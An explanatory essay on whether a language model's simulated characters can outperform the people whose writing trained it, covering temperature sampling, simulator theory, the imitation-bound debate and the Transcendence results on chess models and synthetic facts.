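# How capable can a language model's simulated characters be, compared with the people whose writing trained it?

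## What a simulated character is, and what it means to compare it with its sources

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a vast body of text, most of it by human authors, to predict how a passage continues. The trained model can then write text, such as the rest of a physics lecture or a helpful assistant's reply to a customer's question. The simulated character is the speaker or author whom this text implies, and the source writers are the people whose text formed the training data. People disagree about whether the characters can be more capable than the source writers. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people compare different things under the same name.

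### How a model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) writes this as the conditional probability $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$, where $w_1 \ldots w_n$ is the text so far and $w_{n+1}$ is the next token. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It can produce a whole essay by repeating these steps.

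The probabilities come from training, which the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes. At each position in a training passage, the network receives a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. The training software then adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty. The penalty doesn't measure whether the passage is true or well written. If many source writers get a fact wrong, the model minimizes its average penalty by giving the wrong answer a probability that matches how often it appears.

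Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1. Temperature controls how the program samples from these probabilities. At temperature 1 the program uses them unchanged, and the character names the wrong city four times in ten. At any other temperature $T$ it raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With $T = 0.5$ it squares the probabilities to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, then rescales them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. With $T = 0.1$ Canberra has a probability of about 99.9 per cent. As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Above 1, the probabilities become more equal.

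The character's score on this question has risen from 60 per cent to nearly 100 without any change to the network. But low temperature has drawbacks for other kinds of writing. Jurafsky and Martin point out that always taking the most likely token produces generic and often repetitive text, while sampling at temperature 1 occasionally picks something odd, because the many rare tokens together make up a sizeable share of the probability even though each is unlikely. A temperature that works well for a geography quiz may therefore be a bad choice for a short story.

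### The model and the character

So changing a single number can make the same model produce a better or worse character. The text the model is given matters more. If it is given the first lines of a schoolchild's fractions homework, with two mistakes already in them, the continuation is likely to contain more mistakes. The continuation is more likely to be right if the model is given the top of a professor's solution sheet, and neither character's accuracy is the model's own level of ability.

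*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, centres on this point and calls the model a simulator and its characters simulacra. The same laws of physics govern a student who fails an exam and one who passes, so the failure shows a limit of the student, not of the laws. In the analogy, the model corresponds to the laws and each character to something that moves according to them. The analogy is loose, and janus warns against applying it in full. Physics allows every student who can exist, but a network that never learned calculus cannot write a student who knows it.

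*Simulators* states that a predictive model can simulate agents of any skill, "bounded above but not below by the model's power". A character cannot work out anything the network cannot, but it can be as incompetent as the text calls for, and a better predictor will also write incompetent characters more accurately. Shanahan and colleagues put the model's capacity at no less than the sum of the capacities of all its characters. One character's test score is therefore only a lower limit on what the model can produce. Many different prompts would make a model attempt the same test, so the testers are unlikely to have found the best one.

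A prompt rarely determines a single character. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a model to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model sometimes names a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it never chose one. The same is true of the author a model simulates. Three lines of an answer in physics might come from a good student, a tired lecturer or a crank, and the model's probabilities reflect all of them until further text rules some out. Conditioning means shifting these probabilities through information about the author that is stated or implied in the prompt. A result measured on a given prompt is an average over the authors who might have written it, and a single reply is one draw.

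Most users never see the full range of characters a model can simulate, because developers narrow it. A model trained only to predict the next token of existing text is a base model. Developers then post-train it, usually by showing it instructions with good responses and then applying reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the base model has learned to simulate many real and fictional people, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant, as the default.

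The default character depends on the chat format. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, a post-trained model, the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation. The model treated the words as part of a programmer's notebook file and continued with the file's technical details instead of writing a poem.

Some evidence from inside the networks suggests that the assistant is made out of older characters. Researchers working with Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, prompted three openly available models to play 275 character types, from editor to jester to ghost, and recorded the network's patterns of activity for each. The patterns differed most along a direction with consultants, analysts and evaluators at one end and ghosts and hermits at the other. The assistant was next to the consultants. The researchers found a very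 similar direction in base versions of the models, where it was already associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. These results place the assistant among the characters the model had before post-training, but they don't show how well any of those characters performs, or whether post-training only selects from what the model already has. Marks and colleagues cite one experiment in which small models seemed to gain abilities from scratch after further training on hard chess puzzles.

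### Predicting, performing and portraying

People arguing about how clever a model is often don't distinguish between its abilities to predict text, perform a task in character, and portray a person convincingly.

Language models passed people early at predicting text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had 60 people read passages of web text and make a total of 18,530 guesses at the next token. The people were right 29 per cent of the time. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, was right 56 per cent of the time, and a model more than a thousand times smaller beat every participant. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who each made over 500 guesses, which took roughly five hours, ended between 26 and 32 per cent. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, so part of it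 may come from people's unfamiliarity with how models split text. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that the models may owe their lead to greater general knowledge, and that a good predictor can still be poor at planning.

The small models were still not good writers. Shlegeris and colleagues note that people write more coherent text than GPT-2 did, but were worse at predicting text. Their explanation is that a predictor has to spread its probability over everything that might plausibly come next, including details readers would ignore, while a writer needs only one continuation that works.

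Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) gives a starker example, a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. The writer can easily produce a line by choosing two primes and multiplying them. To predict the factors from the product, a model has to factor it, which becomes infeasible as the primes grow. A model's prediction score, whether high or low, is therefore not a reliable measure of how well its characters perform.

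Most people want to know how well a simulated character performs, such as whether a simulated physicist's derivation holds or a simulated programmer's code runs. The difference between what a model can write and what it does write matters in practice here. According to Marks and colleagues, base models have learned from both good and bad code and can write good code, but often don't, because good code is not always the most probable continuation of the text. A programmer who gets mediocre code from such a model has measured the skill of the file's likely author, which may be lower than the best the model can do.

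A portrayal is judged by how closely it resembles the person portrayed, so a more accurate portrayal can perform worse. A perfect portrayal of an average person performs at an average level. If that character proves a hard theorem, he performs better but no longer resembles an average person. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows a man so well that she can guess which errors he will make and play them on stage. She need not be as error-prone as he is, but the character she plays still gives the wrong answer, and anyone who relies on him gets the error. The comparison with source writers therefore depends on how well the character performs.

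A character can therefore fall short in two ways. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which someone states that water boils at 50°C. The author may have intended the mistake, or may not know any better. Shanahan and colleagues give an example of the second kind, in which a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup plays a well-informed assistant and names France as champions. Asking for a better-informed character is likely to remove only the intended kind of mistake, because a prompt that calls for the world's leading football historian will not supply a result that the network has never seen.

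### Four yardsticks

"The people whose writing trained it" can mean at least four things. To see how much these differ, suppose that a lawyer, a doctor and a journalist wrote all the training text, and that they and a simulated character take the same two exams, each marked out of ten.

| | Law | Medicine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Doctor | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Journalist | 6 | 6 | 12 |
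| Simulated character | 7 | 7 | 14 |

The character beats the average source writer, who scores 6 in each subject, but loses both exams to the best writer in each, who scores 9. A harder standard is one person who matches the best writer on every task, with 9 in both law and medicine. None of the three writers does this, though either score is within human reach. The hardest standard is all the writers working together. They could score above 9 by catching one another's mistakes, and they could answer questions that none of them could answer alone, such as a malpractice case that depends on both a rule of law and a clinical fact.

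The character's total of 14 points on the two exams is higher than the total of any of its sources, but in each subject one of its sources scored higher than it did. Depending on which scores are compared, it would be accurate to report either that the character outdid its sources or that it fell short of them. A claim that a model "exceeds human experts" or "stays below them" therefore means little unless we know whether the experts were tested in their own field or in every subject.

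*Simulators*, an essay by janus, argues that a model can learn at most the regularities in the world that all its training texts together reveal. These may go beyond what the most capable writer knew, and perhaps beyond what all the writers knew between them. The essay concedes that this knowledge may be hard to extract, and a regularity can raise a character's score only if the character uses it.

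The average source writer is harder to define than the table suggests. A writer's influence on training depends on how many tokens they contributed, so someone who posts every day counts for far more than someone who published one letter, and the average over text can differ a good deal from the average over people. The text is also better than what the people who wrote it would produce off the cuff, since, as Yudkowsky notes, much of what is on the internet was crafted over hours or days. A character that writes as well as the average published essay may therefore write better than the average essayist would in a first draft. A test of the model's first attempt sets a different standard depending on whether it uses a person's polished work or what a person wrote in a hurried twenty minutes as the comparison.

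## The argument that a character can be no cleverer than its writers

The imitation bound is the claim that a model trained to imitate people cannot perform better than they do. The informal case for it begins with fiction. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence, and once sent a similar story to the editor John Campbell. Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Law*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives Yudkowsky's later phrasing of the lesson, that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors.

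An author who knew exactly what a cleverer character would think could think it too. Arbital gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Anyone who could predict each of its moves could play equally good chess by making them. This limit applies more to reasoning than to knowledge. The blog post *Spock vs Holmes* (2021) points out that a writer can easily make a character knowledgeable by giving him facts to say, but it is much harder to make him think better than the writer does.

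### From novelists to language models

On 12 April 2023 a user called dr_s posted a question, "Goals of model vs. goals of simulacra?", which now appears in the list of posts on LessWrong's *Simulator Theory* page. LessWrong is a forum whose members write a great deal about AI. In the discussion of the question, one commenter applied the rule about fiction to language models. The argument runs roughly as follows:

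1. A written character is at best as clever as its writer, and probably a bit less clever.
2. A simulated character is a written character, and its writer is in effect the text that trained the model.
3. Developers need so much text that they can't select it closely for quality, so the most plentiful kinds of writing have the most influence.
4. The most plentiful kind is ordinary internet writing. Great novels are a tiny share.
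5. Characters therefore hover around the intelligence that a reader would infer from the internet as a whole.
6. There is too little excellent writing for a model to learn to produce it, so characters can't consistently match the top few per cent of human work.

The commenter held this view tentatively, and allowed that the mediocrity might come from post-training rather than the base model. One supporting remark, that language models seem bad at formal logic and mathematics, was about the models of early 2023 and is no longer true. But the later models that did well in these subjects had also learned from rewards, so their success doesn't show what imitation alone can do.

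Another participant objected that the "writer" is everything humans have ever written, as selected by developers of well above average intelligence, and that a model is also faster than any person, doesn't tire and can run as many copies at once. The first commenter doubted that anyone could curate so much text in detail. The objector then conceded that if a model can call up different characters as needed, an average prompt will call up a character of average intelligence. But the objector maintained that a large enough model should also contain a character who can write high-level physics papers and another who can write great novels. The first commenter disagreed, saying the model had not been trained on enough Tolstoy and Melville to extrapolate from.

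By this point the two agreed about what an ordinary prompt produces and disagreed only about the best that any prompt could produce. The imitation bound has a version for each question. In the weak version, default characters are about average for the training text. In the strong version, no prompt can produce a character better than the best writer of that text.

Suppose that 1,000 people post answers to the same physics problem. 900 are beginners who each have a 40 per cent chance of being right, 99 are graduates with an 80 per cent chance, and one is a specialist with a 99 per cent chance. A base model learns these proportions perfectly, and a program samples from it at temperature 1. If the prompt contains only the problem, the character will be right about 44 per cent of the time, as the weak version predicts. If the prompt makes clear that the specialist is writing, the figure could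 rise to 99 per cent. It can't go higher, because a mixture of writers can't be right more often than the best writer in it. There is a formal proof along these lines for a perfect imitator at temperature 1.

The claim that excellent text is too scarce is separate from both versions. The model was trained on one answer by the specialist and 999 by other people, so it may have learned her vocabulary but little of her physics. In that case, a prompt that names her will produce a graduate's answer in a specialist's style. More text from specialists would fix that, whereas the strong version would apply however much of their text the model was trained on.

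The two versions also need different evidence. A mediocre reply to a plain prompt supports only the weak version. One prompt that reliably produces a character better than every source writer would refute the strong version, but failed prompts can never quite prove it. *Bits In, Bits Out*, a more recent essay, confuses the two versions. It looks for signs that language models have improved civilization's text as a whole, finds none, and treats this as a reason to doubt that the models are a source of intelligence to rival humans. But the quality of all published text depends mostly on what people ask for and choose to publish. Millions of requests for routine emails would leave the average unchanged, even if the same models could write a first-rate physics paper on request.

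The weak version also applies mainly to base models. Developers chose the assistant that most users meet partly because it gives good answers, so there is no particular reason to expect it to be only as capable as the average writer on the internet.

### How far the comparison with fiction holds

Novelists write characters who seem cleverer than the novelists themselves, and Arbital describes how. An author can plant whatever the hero will need in an earlier chapter, choose only puzzles the hero can solve, and decide that a plan which merely sounds good will work. The author also has more time than the character. Larry Niven, another science-fiction writer, observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. Yudkowsky thinks such tricks let a character display somewhat more intelligence than the author put into the work, but don't help if the author put in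 none.

Most of these tricks improve only the portrayal. If a model writes a detective story, it supplies both the crime and the solution, so its detective can look as brilliant as Sherlock Holmes. A novelist still has an advantage, because the model writes from beginning to end and can't go back to plant a clue unless someone has it revise the draft. The tricks don't help when a user asks a simulated programmer to repair a real program, because the user has chosen the problem and the character's claims don't affect whether the repaired program runs.

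A novelist can spend months on a character's few seconds of thought. With a language model the advantage in time is reversed, because the model has a fixed amount of computation for each token, even in a sentence that took its source writer a day to work out. Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* puts that amount at some 200 serial steps for GPT-4. A simulated character can gain some time by writing out intermediate steps before answering. Of the novelist's advantages, research carries over best, since a large network has absorbed more facts than any novelist could look up.

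A bigger problem with the comparison is that it's unclear who the author is. In the LessWrong argument, the author is the training text, but the network produces the new writing. Researchers at Anthropic describe a model before post-training as "somewhat like an author" who has to model the psychology of the characters in a story. On that reading, the source writers are more like the people a novelist has met and the books she has read, and a novelist's characters can be cleverer than her average acquaintance.

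If the network is the author, Vinge's rule limits a character to what the network can work out, the limit janus described in *Simulators*. This limit is at the human level only if the network has learned nothing beyond what the source writers could do. The fiction analogy gives no reason to believe that, so the case for a human-level limit has to come from how models learn.

### Running out of clever text

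Roger Dearnaley makes such a case in *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* (2023). "Foom" is slang for a runaway process in which AI systems rapidly build ever more intelligent successors, and Dearnaley aims to show that language models may not support one. Dearnaley measures ability by IQ, which averages 100. On the usual scale, about one person in 30,000 scores 160 or more, about one in 20 million scores 180 or more, and the expected number of people alive who would score 200 is less than one.

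Dearnaley accepts that the network's own computation limits how clever a character can be. To set that limit aside, he imagines a network large enough to simulate a person with an IQ of 1,000, if such a number means anything. As a base model, it would never do so, because nobody with an IQ much above 200 has written text for it to learn from. It would use its extra capacity to portray ordinary people more accurately, without making them any cleverer.

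Post-training and prompting might then raise the characters' IQs above the range in the training data. That data includes a little text by people with IQs up to about 160, and a model might extend the trend from 80 to 160 a little further. Dearnaley guesses that it would "probably" reach 180, "maybe" 200 and "perhaps" 220, and he generously allows 240 for the rest of the argument.

Dearnaley expects this extrapolation to get harder with distance. A cleverer person solves the same problems faster and with fewer mistakes, and has a larger vocabulary and more skills. A model could extend these trends fairly easily. But a cleverer person can also sometimes solve problems that a less clever one never would, and it is hard to guess which problems without having seen an example. These new abilities also combine in unexpected ways. It is hardest to foresee what such people would achieve if they had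 grown up among equals, with teachers and books at their own level. Dearnaley thinks these less predictable effects matter more than speed and vocabulary. As evidence of the difficulty, he mentions film writers, whose genius characters tend to make the same predictable mistakes.

Dearnaley argues that to go beyond 240, developers would need the 240-level characters to write at least another internet's worth of text, and would then have to train a new model on it. If the new model needs 2.4 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as one that simulates people at 100, then under the scaling rules he relies on, it should also need 2.4 times as much training text. Each token would also take 2.4 times as much compute to produce, so the whole text would take 2.4 × 2.4, or nearly six, times the compute needed to generate the present internet with characters at 100. Each further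 step up would bring a similar increase, and this leaves out any real experiments that the simulated scientists would have to run.

The numbers give the argument little support. An IQ score records how a person ranks among other people, so an IQ of 240 isn't 2.4 times as much intelligence as an IQ of 100. Dearnaley also suspects that the true requirement is higher, and he didn't test how far any model can extrapolate. Without the numbers, the argument still makes a reasonable point about evidence. Training corrects a model by comparing its output with human text, so it can't correct the model's idea of how someone cleverer than any human would write.

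Dearnaley's argument is sometimes closer to the opposite of the strong version. He predicts a soft ceiling somewhat above the level of the best human writer. If the best source writers are at about 160 and a character can reach 180 or 200, the character is cleverer than all of them.

Dearnaley also concedes that a very capable model could surpass individual writers in one way. The internet contains many texts, such as Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, that groups of people with IQs of roughly 100 to 145 wrote slowly, with much debate and many rounds of editing. He expects such a model to learn to produce text of this quality in a single pass, and he calls that ability superhuman. A character who writes a sound encyclopedia article this way does better than any of the article's editors could alone at the same speed, but no better than the editors did together. Dearnaley thinks that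 this kind of gain must level off.

Several readers questioned whether ability forms a single scale. One cited recognizing faces, which some people can't do whatever their IQ, and suggested that developers could train a model far past the human level in a particular skill, such as reasoning about probabilities. The reply was that such narrow skills are easier, but the argument concerns general intelligence. In a postscript, Dearnaley also made an exception for subjects such as mathematics, where software can check the answers.

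Another reader raises a more fundamental objection, that text depends on the world as well as on the minds of its writers. Dearnaley treats text as the product of minds, so that text by people of a given intelligence can teach a model only about intelligence up to that level. But to predict an ordinary social media post from a year in the future, a model would need to understand politics and economics better than anyone does. To predict a paper in experimental physics very accurately, it might need to understand physics better than its authors did, because they didn't have to guess the result.

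### Predicting is harder than writing

This idea is central to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box, predicting the next word of everything on the internet, and to consider whether this could require more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it has. His example of prime numbers and their products suggests that it could. Another example uses hash functions, which turn any text into a short string of characters. A computer can calculate the string instantly, but for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string.

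Suppose a web page gives a hash followed by the text that produced it. The person who made the page ran a program on the text and put the resulting hash first, which took no special ability. A model that reads the page from the beginning has to predict the text from the hash. If the text is a random word from a list of 60,000, a model that can't reverse the hash can do no better than give each word an equal probability, for an average penalty of 11.0. A model that could reverse it would have a penalty close to zero. Training therefore favours a skill that nobody has, including the person who made the page.

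The same holds for more ordinary text. Suppose a set of scientific papers each report whether a treatment worked, and the best experts, asked in advance, would predict each result with 70 per cent confidence and be right 70 per cent of the time. A model with the same ability would have an average penalty of 0.61 at the word that gives the result. A model that understood the biology well enough to be right 90 per cent of the time, with matching confidence, would have an average penalty of 0.33. The penalty keeps falling as the model's knowledge of the treatments improves beyond the experts' level. This is also true of weather records, server logs and every other text in which people report something they didn't make up.

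So it is a mistake to argue, as people commonly do, that models must stop at the human level because the internet is human-level text. In a discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* on another forum, one commenter reported hearing this argument from skilled Google engineers, who gave it up when they heard the hash example.

But a reward for a skill doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it, as the example of large primes shows. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that the task has no ceiling at the human level, but objected that one can infer very little from this about what a given model will do. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and the prize money doesn't make them able to. Models have limited computation and will use it where it reduces the penalty most. Kulveit applied this to the errors that Yudkowsky's imagined actress foresees. If the errors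 are systematic, copying the process that produces them is often the way to predict them that takes the least computation. Random errors are hardly worth trying to predict. A real model may therefore resemble the people it predicts more than Yudkowsky's examples suggest.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made a related point with a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, and in that sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player who ignores the encrypted message and picks at random still wins a third of the time. If a trained model also wins a third of its games, the difficulty of perfect play is no evidence that the model is clever. Models are far from predicting the internet perfectly, so the difficulty of doing so is also poor evidence of their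 ability.

Even a model that learns a superhuman skill may not give that skill to its characters. A network that could reverse hashes would use the skill on the web page of hashes, because the correct text comes next there. But if a user asked it to continue a story in which a student is challenged to reverse a hash, the most likely continuation is that the student fails, as any real student would. In the reports on treatments, by contrast, a simulated scientist who writes up an experiment that never took place would usually state the result that the experiment would have had. So whether a character benefits from the network's knowledge depends on whether the text reports what happened in the world or what a person thought about it.

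Christiano proposed testing where a model's useful ability comes from by asking it to predict the outcome of a news story directly, and then asking it to write out a person's step-by-step reasoning about the same story. If the reasoning gives better predictions, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people use, and those steps work for the same reasons they work for people. Writing in 2023, he thought each method was better in some ways. Direct prediction could draw on a lot of unspoken knowledge about news stories that no person has, while imitating human reasoning seemed more useful for most economically valuable work. He expected that a model close to perfect prediction would not need the human steps, but that AI would transform the world well before models reached that point. For the models people use in practice, he considered the source of their ability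 an empirical question.

A commenter called titotal imagined an advanced model trained on every recorded chess game between humans and on none involving computers. The model would try to predict the move Magnus Carlsen would make at his best in a given position. This would take a brilliant understanding of chess, but the model would still lose to Stockfish, a program designed to win rather than to predict people. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the outcome before the events that led to it. If the training records name the winner above the moves, a user can start a new record by stating that White wins, and a good enough predictor could then play better than any human.

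A single move shows how such a header could help. Suppose that in some position 90 per cent of human players choose a safe move that wins 40 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent choose a sharp move that wins 80 per cent of the time. Without the header, a simulated player wins 44 per cent of games from there. With the header, the model weights each move by how often people play it and then win, which is 0.36 for the safe move and 0.08 for the sharp one. Rescaled, these give probabilities of 82 and 18 per cent, and the simulated player's chance of winning rises to about 47 per cent, before counting any gains on later moves. That is better than the average player but much worse than one who always finds the sharp move. For the superhuman play that Shlomi described, the gains from many moves would have to add up to more than the best humans' advantage over the average player. In his reply, titotal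 could not rule this out, but maintained that the model would still be matching patterns in human games, a limitation that Stockfish does not have.

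## Averaging out mistakes: how a model can beat everyone it learned from

The formal proof of the imitation bound applies only when a program samples from the model's probabilities exactly as the model learned them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the proof, shows how sampling at a lower temperature avoids the bound, and tests the idea on chess models trained only on weak players' games. The gain it describes comes from error averaging, in which a model outperforms every source because the sources' separate mistakes cancel out.

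### The proof at temperature 1

Suppose that $k$ people produced the training data. Zhang and colleagues call them experts, though they may be quite bad at the task. Given an input $x$, such as a question or a chess position, expert $i$ produces the output $y$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. For each input, an expert picked at random supplies the output, so every expert is equally represented on every input. The training data as a whole then follow the mixture

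$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x).$$

A reward $r(x, y)$ gives the value of each output, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An expert's score, $R(f_i)$, is the expert's average reward on a test. Zhang and colleagues say a model achieves "transcendence" if it scores higher than the best expert.

They also idealize the model, giving it unlimited data and the ability to learn any pattern, so that it learns $\bar f$ exactly. At temperature 1 it answers by drawing from $\bar f$, which amounts to picking one of the experts at random and giving that expert's answer. Its expected score is therefore the average of the experts' scores:

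$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

At temperature 1, a perfect imitator's score is the average of its experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's. If three experts score 50, 60 and 90 per cent, the model scores about 67. This is Proposition 1 of the paper, and it makes the strong version of the imitation bound exact for such a model.

The experts don't need to be equally represented in the data, but each expert's share has to stay the same from question to question. If one expert wrote half of the data on every question, the model's score would be a weighted average of the experts' scores, which still can't exceed the best expert's. In practice, people write more about what they know, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that without their assumption of equal representation, a model might beat its best source even at temperature 1.

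### How a lower temperature turns the model into a vote

Near temperature 0, the program picks the output with the most support among the experts, so the character gives that answer. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, but the winning answer needs only more support than any other, not more than half.

Suppose that each writer answers a question correctly 40 per cent of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10 per cent of the time. At temperature 1, the character is right 40 per cent of the time, like everyone it learned from. At temperature 0.5, the program squares the probabilities, which gives 0.16 for the right answer and 0.01 for each wrong one. The seven squares add up to 0.22, so the character is right with probability 0.16/0.22, or about 73 per cent of the time. If the program always takes the most likely answer, the character is right every time.

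Now suppose the writers are still right 40 per cent of the time, but all their errors are the same popular misconception. The wrong answer then has a probability of 60 per cent, so lowering the temperature makes the character wrong more often.

| Temperature | Right, if errors spread over six answers | Right, if all errors fall on one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
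| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The same arithmetic applies to the 1,000 people answering a physics problem in the previous section, about 44 per cent of whose answers were right. If no wrong answer is as common as the right one, a character at a temperature near 0 is always right. It does better than even the specialist, and the prompt doesn't have to mention her.

In general, a character beats the best expert at any sufficiently low temperature if and only if it does so when it always takes the likeliest output (Proposition 2). The paper applies temperature to the probabilities themselves, whereas the usual definition applies it to their logarithms. The two definitions give different probabilities at intermediate temperatures, but both lead to choosing the likeliest output as the temperature approaches 0.

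The votes can all come from one person. Proposition 3 concerns a single expert who knows the best output but sometimes picks one at random. Imagine a clerk who chooses among ten options and picks at random 30 per cent of the time. Including lucky guesses, the clerk is right 73 per cent of the time and chooses each wrong option 3 per cent of the time. A model trained on enough of the clerk's decisions will always be right at a low temperature, because it reproduces the clerk's judgment without the lapses. Psychologists and statisticians knew a version of this effect long before language models. A simple formula built to predict an expert's judgments often does better than the expert, because it is more consistent.

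Proposition 4 covers experts who each know one subject perfectly and guess at random in the others. Suppose there are five experts and ten options per question. When their answers are averaged, the expert who knows the subject adds 20 percentage points to the right answer, and the other four spread their 80 points evenly, 8 to each option. The right answer therefore has 28 per cent and each wrong answer has 8, so a low-temperature character is right in all five subjects. Each expert alone would score 28 per cent on a test that covered the subjects equally. Averaging works here only because the four experts who don't know the answer guess evenly.

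### Chess models that learned from beginners

Chess is a good place to test the theory because ratings measure players' skill fairly precisely. Maia is an earlier family of models that predict people's moves, with each version trained on players of a particular rating. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues write in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every version plays better than the players it imitates. They compare playing against the 1100 version to playing against a committee of players rated 1100, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. In a blog post also titled *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) report that a Maia model trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 consistently plays at about 1500, and that this gave them the idea for their research.

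Zhang and colleagues trained three networks, each with 50 million parameters, on chess games that people played on Lichess in 2023. The first learned only from players rated up to 1000, the second from those up to 1300 and the third from those up to 1500, which is about average. Each game was a line of text listing the moves and the result, without board positions, the rules or the players' ratings.

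To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against Stockfish, 100 at each of three levels. They had already worked out Stockfish's rating at these levels by having it play Maia bots on Lichess. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature. The model capped at 1000 led the best players in its training data by nearly 500 points, which corresponds to an expected score of more than 90 per cent, so it should beat them in most games.

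The theory assumes that every expert has dealt with every input. But after about move 15, almost every position is new, so the training data contain no earlier players' moves to count as votes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network handles new positions by treating similar ones alike, and they found that its internal patterns reflect which side is ahead. The "vote" is then the network's estimate of what a crowd of weak players would choose in a position that none of them has seen.

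Averaging can also remove the effects of people's circumstances, such as time pressure. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) points out that a model without access to the clock learns a single average of relaxed and hurried play. It keeps playing well in the last seconds of a game, when people play worst. Some of its advantage over the people it learned from may therefore come from their lack of time rather than lack of skill.

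### Where the extra rating points came from

Zhang and colleagues looked for the moves that made the difference. They took 100 games that their weakest-trained model played at temperature 0.001 against the lowest of the three Stockfish levels. For each of the model's moves, they drew 100 alternatives from the same model at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The average chance of winning was 37.8 per cent at temperature 1 and 39.95 per cent at temperature 0.001.

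The gain of about two percentage points came from relatively large improvements, sometimes of more than five points, in a small number of positions. In one of the paper's examples, White has pinned Black's rook to the queen, and Black loses heavily unless the rook moves to one square. At temperature 1, the model sometimes chose a losing move. As the researchers lowered the temperature, the probability concentrated on the move that saves Black.

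Rare blunders matter a lot because each game gives a player many chances to make one. The games in this test lasted 38 moves on average. A player who blunders on one move in 20 gets through 38 moves without a blunder only about one time in seven.

The model mostly gained consistency, not brilliance. In most positions many weak players would find the move it chose, but no weak player would keep finding such moves for a whole game. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23 to 30 per cent, and it was still more likely to lose than to win against the lowest of the three levels. Zhang and colleagues therefore deny that their results show a model producing solutions that human experts couldn't devise.

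The researchers attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity among its sources. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, so removing the mistakes leaves play at the 1500 level. But a player rated 1500 lacks some of what a player rated 2000 knows, and removing mistakes can't supply that knowledge.

To check this, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. Moves varied most among players rated up to 1000, less among those rated up to 1300, and least among those rated up to 1500. This fits their explanation, but the evidence is limited because they had only three models to compare, and positions common enough to measure occur mostly in openings and endgames. Less variety could also mean that better players more often agree on the right move, which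 would leave fewer errors to average out.

All three models ended up at about 1500, but the size of the network can't have been what stopped the third one there, because a network of the same size has since played better. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) matched several public chess models against a larger network trained on players rated 1800 and above. The model trained on players up to 1500 took 11 per cent of the points. Chess-GPT, which is the same size but had no rating cap on its training games, took 28 per cent, which puts it nearly 200 rating points higher. More training might still have helped the third model.

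### A hundred badly informed writers

Zhang and colleagues also asked several language models questions about Wikipedia passages, and the models scored better at lower temperatures. They didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training text, so this shows only that low temperature helps when a question has a definite answer. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made that comparison possible by inventing both the writers and the facts.

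The researchers started from a real database of facts and replaced the names with fictional ones, so that no model could already know the answers. They then created simulated writers who each knew a fixed share of the facts and held a plausible false belief about each of the rest, such as the wrong country or occupation. The writers produced 10 million short paragraphs stating their beliefs, true or false, in plain sentences. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on these paragraphs and then had it complete the original facts.

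With 100 writers who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts, the model got more than 80 per cent right when it always chose the most likely answer. When it sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy was close to the writers'. This is a much clearer case than chess, because every writer knew equally little and the researchers knew exactly what each one believed.

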